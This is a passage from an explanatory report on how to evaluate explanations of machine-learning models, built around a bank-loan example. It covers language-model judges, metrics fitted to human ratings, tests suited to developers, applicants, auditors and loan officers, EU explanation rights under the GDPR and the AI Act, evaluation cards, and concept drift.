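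This is stronger validation than most machine substitutes have had. The substitute probably succeeded partly because the program and the participants do the same task with the same images, and because researchers had tuned the similarity measure to human judgments. But the test uses images that activate the part very strongly or very weakly, so a high score does not show that people would understand what the part does at moderate activation.

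### Machines that rate explanations

A language model can also act as a judge, rating an explanation instead of predicting anything. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they evaluate explanations. All nine said that automated judges and metrics were becoming popular. The five from large technology companies said judges were almost always the default for open-ended text, because these participants had to work quickly and could seldom wait for human ratings. One professor usually collects human ratings for a small part of the data and compares them with the machine's.

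Participants were less comfortable with what the ratings meant. One said the most important issue was "making sense of the score", and another trusted a score if it matched their own judgment. The interviews are a guide to practice among nine people rather than across the whole field. Three of the nine had not evaluated explanations directly and spoke from experience with tasks such as translation and summarization.

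Splitting a rating into smaller questions makes it easier to check. Hossain and colleagues use a score called visual fidelity, from earlier work by He and others, to rate explanations of a model's answers about images. A program turns each claim in the explanation into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the traffic light is red, and a second model answers the questions from the image. The score is the share answered yes. It tests whether the explanation is true of the image, not whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model might have answered the original question from its wording alone and then described the traffic light correctly.

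He and others also showed such scores to people who could not see the image, and found that the scores could help them judge whether the model's answer was reliable. This is better evidence that the scores are useful for this purpose than agreement with other ratings. Hossain and colleagues built a tool that lets evaluators inspect the evidence behind each score. In a test, 16 researchers and practitioners found more potential problems in explanations and scores with the tool than with a simple table.

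Chen and colleagues and Limpijankit and colleagues found that machines agree with people, but their machines checked whether an answer followed from an explanation or whether a piece of information appeared in a text. Those tasks have fairly definite answers. Whether an explanation is convincing is more a matter of opinion, so their evidence does not carry over to ratings like these. For ratings of other kinds of text, including simplified sentences, product descriptions and travel plans, *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.33 between two language-model judges and people.

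### Metrics fitted to human ratings

Ryan and colleagues' method, also called *AutoMetrics*, builds a better substitute from fewer than 100 human ratings. A language model first proposes criteria for a judge to score the outputs on, such as clarity or amount of detail. The method then adds suitable metrics from a collection of 48. Finally, it uses regression to weight the scores so that their total follows the human ratings as closely as possible.

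With the better of the two language models, the fitted metrics' rank correlations with human ratings (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.15 to 0.38 across five tasks and were higher than the judge's on every task. A correlation of 0.38 means that, ignoring ties, the metric puts about 69 per cent of pairs in the same order as people do, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The results depended on the language model. For travel plans, the correlation was 0.37 with one model and −0.03 with the other.

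None of the five tasks involved explanations of a model, so it is unclear how well the method would work for such explanations. The closest evidence is discouraging. Liedeker and colleagues fitted combinations of scores to ratings of counterfactual explanations, but the combinations predicted those ratings poorly. *AutoMetrics* might do better because it can add criteria that match what people notice, such as whether the suggested change is realistic.

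A fitted metric also reproduces any flaws in the ratings. If the bank's customers prefer plausible explanations to faithful ones, a metric that fits their ratings well will score plausible explanations above faithful ones. The bank could instead run a simulation test with a sample of customers and fit the metric to how often each explanation led them to predict the model's output correctly. It should then check the metric on explanations and customers left out of the fitting, and repeat the check whenever it changes the model or the explainer.

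## Which measure fits which purpose?

The bank's explanations need a separate test for each purpose they might serve. A developer may want to find a fault in the model, the woman the bank refused may want to contest the decision, an auditor may want to know whether the model discriminates, and a loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation.

| Purpose | Scope of explanation | Measure | Result that counts as failure |
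|---|---|---|---|
| Developer finds a fault | Global, or local explanations of many errors | Developers examine models with and without planted faults | They tell the two apart no better than without explanations |
| Applicant contests a decision | Local | A program checks the named change on the model, then recipients look for grounds to object | The change does not alter the decision, or recipients miss planted errors |
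| Auditor checks for discrimination | Global, with results for each group | Surrogate fidelity by group, then a test on models known to discriminate | Fidelity is much lower for one group, or auditors clear a discriminating model |
| Loan officer weighs advice | Local | Decision task, scored separately for right and wrong advice | Officers' mistakes cost more than with the advice alone |

### A developer looking for a fault

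Stefanowski describes how networks trained on photographs of faces tended to classify people wearing neckties as not smiling. Neckties were also highly correlated with gender in the data, so a network could use them as a stand-in for gender. His team used heat maps to detect the bias, then applied several methods that make a trained network ignore an unwanted concept. Most of these methods shifted the heat maps away from the bias and improved the networks' scores for fairness between groups.

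The better fairness scores are stronger evidence that the model was repaired than the new heat maps are, because the scores do not depend on the explainer. But the case does not show that the developers needed heat maps. Once someone had thought of neckties, a table of error rates for people with and without them would have revealed the same problem.

A test with planted faults can show whether explanations help developers recognise faulty models. In an invented example, developers examine 40 models, half of them faulty. Without explanations, they report a fault in 40 per cent of the faulty models and 15 per cent of the sound ones. With explanations, these rates rise to 70 and 45 per cent. Correct detections and false alarms both rise by 30 percentage points, so the explanations have made the developers more likely to report faults but no better at recognising them.

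Plausibility ratings would be a particularly bad measure here. A heat map that highlights a necktie as a reason for "not smiling" would get a low rating because it looks absurd, but the developer needs to see it.

### An applicant contesting a decision

If the bank tells the woman that she would have got the loan with debts below 25 per cent of her income, a program can test this by entering a lower figure and checking whether the model accepts her. An explanation that fails this validity check is false, even if it is clear.

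Researchers also score counterfactual explanations on how small and how few the changes are, whether the altered case is realistic, and whether the person could make the changes. Stefanowski points out that these criteria often conflict and that no single method is best on all of them. He and his colleagues therefore collected explanations from several methods and removed any that another explanation matched or beat on every criterion. From the rest, they chose the one that came closest to the best values on all the criteria together.

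The choice of criteria should depend on what the applicant wants to do. If she wants to apply again next year, she needs an explanation she can act on, which must not tell her to change her age. But if the model refused her at 62 and would have accepted her at 40, her age may be the best ground for a challenge, and an explainer that scores perfectly on whether she can act on its explanations would never mention it.

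The bank also needs to know whether recipients can use a valid explanation. It could give people fictional applicants' files, some with an error, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else. One group would see only the refusal, and another would also see the explanation. If both groups found the same share of errors, the explanation would have failed, even if people called it clear.

### An auditor checking for discrimination

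An auditor with access to the model can start without an explainer, by comparing decisions across groups and changing one protected feature at a time. Two common measures are demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a favourable prediction, and equalised odds, which compares error rates. Both evaluate the model rather than its explanation. The auditor needs a faithful explanation to find out where a difference comes from.

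The necktie case shows that a model can still discriminate by gender when a list of feature importances gives gender a zero. The test should therefore include models that discriminate through a stand-in, and models whose developers have tried to hide the discrimination, as Slack and others did with SHAP. The auditor should also measure a surrogate's fidelity for each group, since the average can hide low fidelity for some groups.

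### A loan officer weighing the model's advice

The decision task is the most direct measure for a professional, but its results can be hard to judge. Suppose officers review 1,000 applications, and the model's advice is right on 900 and wrong on 100.

| | Advice alone | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officers overrule right advice | 135 | 72 |
| Officers accept wrong advice | 40 | 60 |
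| **Wrong decisions** | **175** | **132** |

With the explanation, officers' accuracy rises from 82.5 to 86.8 per cent. They overrule right advice 63 fewer times but accept wrong advice 20 more times. The explanation therefore does harm overall if accepting wrong advice is more than about three times as bad as overruling right advice (63/20 = 3.15). The bank should settle this ratio before the study, so that it isn't tempted to choose one that suits the result.

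### What European law requires

Three provisions are relevant to these purposes: one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and two in the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. In the AI Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as the bank. None of the three provisions prescribes a test, so the last column of the table contains suggestions.

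| Provision | What it concerns | Who must be able to understand | Test that could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | One automated decision and the procedure behind it | The person affected | Recipients say which of their data counted, and look for planted errors |
| AI Act, Article 86 | One decision based on a high-risk system's output | The person affected | Recipients say what the system contributed and why the decision went against them |
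| AI Act, Article 13 | The system as a whole | The deployer | Staff answer questions about the system's limits and do a decision task |

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, but the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

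The Court held that a person in her position can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision whose reasons they do not understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that the Austrian judges could accept information about how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not say that one would always be enough.

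The ruling thus requires explanations to be both faithful and intelligible. If the real assessment did not weight the data equally, the company's statement was easy to understand but unfaithful. An automated check against the model could have exposed this, but a test of comprehension would not have. A court-appointed expert wanted the woman to receive the formula, her value for each factor and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could verify the explanation herself. The Court of Justice ruled that if a company considers such information a trade secret, or finds other people's data in it, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can then test the explanation for faithfulness.

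The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which people take part, such as when a loan officer sees the model's estimate and then refuses the applicant. Deployers must give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. Article 86 concerns high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, notes that the article matters only where the GDPR does not already provide a right to an explanation.

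A SHAP attribution, even a faithful one, would not be enough under Article 86 if the officer had reasons of her own. It explains only the model's estimate of 31 per cent, and the decision may also have rested on something she noticed in the file.

Article 13 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to include instructions they can understand. It does not give the applicant an explanation. A bank's staff may understand an explanation that its customers do not, so evidence gathered for Article 13 would not count as evidence for the other two provisions.

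The GDPR right already applies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Article 13 until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk under Annex I, which concerns regulated products. It left Article 86 unchanged. The postponement covers only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*, 2026), so it applies from the Act's general starting date. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that this date is still 2 August 2026.

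The right may have little effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The Omnibus also exempts systems already in use by then unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. On a literal reading, the bank's customers could not invoke Article 86 against its current model even in 2028, unless the bank had significantly changed the model's design. They would still have their GDPR right if the decision was fully automated.

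### Should automated checks come first?

Automated checks are cheaper and easier to repeat than studies with people, so an evaluator could run them first and then test only the explanations that pass with people.

*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) gives another reason for separating the two, which is that an explainer has several parts and a test of the whole cannot show which one failed. If loan officers make poor decisions with LIME, for example, the cause may be faulty sampling of altered inputs or a confusing chart. Sokol and Vogt recommend testing explainers the way engineers test software, first checking each component alone, then in combination, then within the whole application, and finally checking whether the application meets its users' needs. Automated checks would show whether the calculations are correct, while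 studies with people would show whether the presentation works in a particular setting, though their results might not hold in another.

On this view, neither kind of evaluation can replace the other. Sokol and Vogt consider it wasted effort to produce a correct explanation that nobody can use, and dangerous to produce an effective but incorrect one. Checking correctness first reduces the risk that a study with people will favour a persuasive but incorrect explanation. Testing correctness separately also helps when someone rejects an explanation that the automated checks have shown to be faithful, because then either the model relies on an accidental pattern in the data or the person's beliefs are wrong.

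Sokol and Vogt go further and argue that a new method for producing a familiar type of explanation, such as a counterfactual, needs only automated validation, because researchers have already tested that type with people. The evidence does not support this, since people may not understand a new method's explanations even when the format is familiar. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, people found some versions of SHAP much clearer than others, although the format was identical. Many of Xuan and colleagues' participants misunderstood a counterfactual explanation.

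The main objection to filtering is that it may discard the explainers people would have found most useful, since automated scores have predicted people's results poorly. Suppose the bank has 20 candidate explainers and tests only the five with the best deletion scores. If those scores are unrelated to how well the explainers help loan officers, the most helpful one has only a 25 per cent chance of being tested.

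A filter can also exclude explanations because of their form. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, researchers interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews and used their answers to instruct a language model to write explanations. In a second study, 166 people compared these explanations with highlighted words. The written explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction and support for decisions. But a written explanation does not rank the words of a review, so an evaluator cannot compute a deletion score for it and might leave it out.

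This supports the objection only moderately, because the participants rated the explanations and the study did not establish that they detected more fake reviews. Participants also found the written explanations more persuasive and trusted them more, which would be harmful if the explanations misdescribed the classifier.

How serious the objection is depends on the purpose. When an applicant wants to contest a decision, the bank can safely discard a counterfactual explanation whose suggested change does not alter the model's output, because the explanation is false however clear it is. For a loan officer, an explanation can be helpful without being faithful, like the heat-map in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, and a strict faithfulness test would reject it. The bank should therefore use the filter to reject explanations with faults that rule them out for the purpose, not to pick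 the highest-scoring ones.

It can also check the filter by testing a few of the rejected explainers with people. If 5 of 15 rejected explainers were better than every survivor, a random sample of three would include at least one of those five 74 per cent of the time. Testing the sample takes three more studies, while testing all the rejected explainers would take fifteen.

### Evaluation cards

An evaluator who wants to build such a filter needs to know what each score can detect. Gipiškis and Kurasova modelled their proposed evaluation card on the "model cards" and "datasheets" that developers already publish for models and datasets. The card has four parts:

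- **Identity:** the score's name, the properties it is meant to capture, and which of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation it belongs to.
- **Scope and context:** the type of model and data, whether the explanations are local or global, and all the assumptions behind the score.
- **Implementation and validation:** whether code is available, how sensitive and stable the score is, how it correlates with related scores, how an explainer could exploit it, and when it is known to fail.
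- **Relationships and limitations:** which other scores target the same property, where they disagree, which property takes priority in the intended use, and when not to use the score.

Authors may leave a field blank only if they explain why it does not apply. Stating the level of evaluation should make it harder to draw conclusions about people from a score obtained without them. The question about priorities is the most useful for matching a measure to a purpose. In the sample card, deletion takes priority over insertion when a safety auditor needs to identify the features the model would not work without.

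The card requires less evidence from people. It has a field for how a score correlates with related scores, but no separate field for whether the score predicts how people perform with the explanations. It is also meant for studies that introduce a new score, so a bank that applied an existing score would not have to fill it in. Gipiškis and Kurasova want conferences to adopt the cards gradually, starting with workshops, and suggest that language models could draft the factual fields while researchers write those that require judgement.

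### When the data change

A test result can also become outdated. For example, the relationship between applicants' details and their repayments may change in a recession. Researchers call this kind of change concept drift. Stefanowski warns that it can make explanations stale or misleading, and that existing measures assess explanations only at single points in time.

Explanations can change even if the model does not. The bank's average estimate was 12 per cent, so the SHAP values for the woman's estimate of 31 per cent added up to 19 points. If riskier people apply and the average rises to 16 per cent, the values for an identical applicant will add up to only 15 points, although the model's estimate is still 31 per cent. An evaluator who compared the two explanations might wrongly conclude that the model had changed or that the explainer was unstable.

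When the bank retrains the model, old advice may stop working. Suppose the bank gave 1,000 refused applicants a counterfactual explanation last year, and every explanation was valid at the time. If the new model would accept only 820 of these applicants after they made the suggested changes, the other 180 could follow the advice and still be refused. The bank would discover this only by running the old explanations through the new model.

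Stefanowski and his colleagues have proposed ways to measure such changes. One uses prototypes, which are typical cases that represent a model's predictions. It measures how far the prototypes move between two dates and how many cases switch from one prototype to another. In experiments on artificial and real data, these measures helped detect drift. Another approach finds a change that would reverse the decision for a whole group of similar people, then uses cosine similarity to compare the direction of that change before and after the drift. A cosine similarity of 1 means the direction is the same.

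Cosine similarity does not reflect the size of a change. If a group of applicants had to cut their debts by 10 per cent of income last year and must cut them by 20 per cent this year, the similarity is 1, even though the requirement has doubled. An evaluator would have to report the size as well. Neither approach shows whether the explanations were faithful on either date, since a change can come from the model or from an error by the explainer.

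An outdated explanation is useless to someone who wants to apply again, but it may be the right one for someone contesting last year's refusal. The Court of Justice's ruling concerns the procedure that the company actually applied, so an explanation of the retrained model would describe the wrong procedure. To produce and check the right explanation, the bank has to keep the old model and the data from which it calculated the average.
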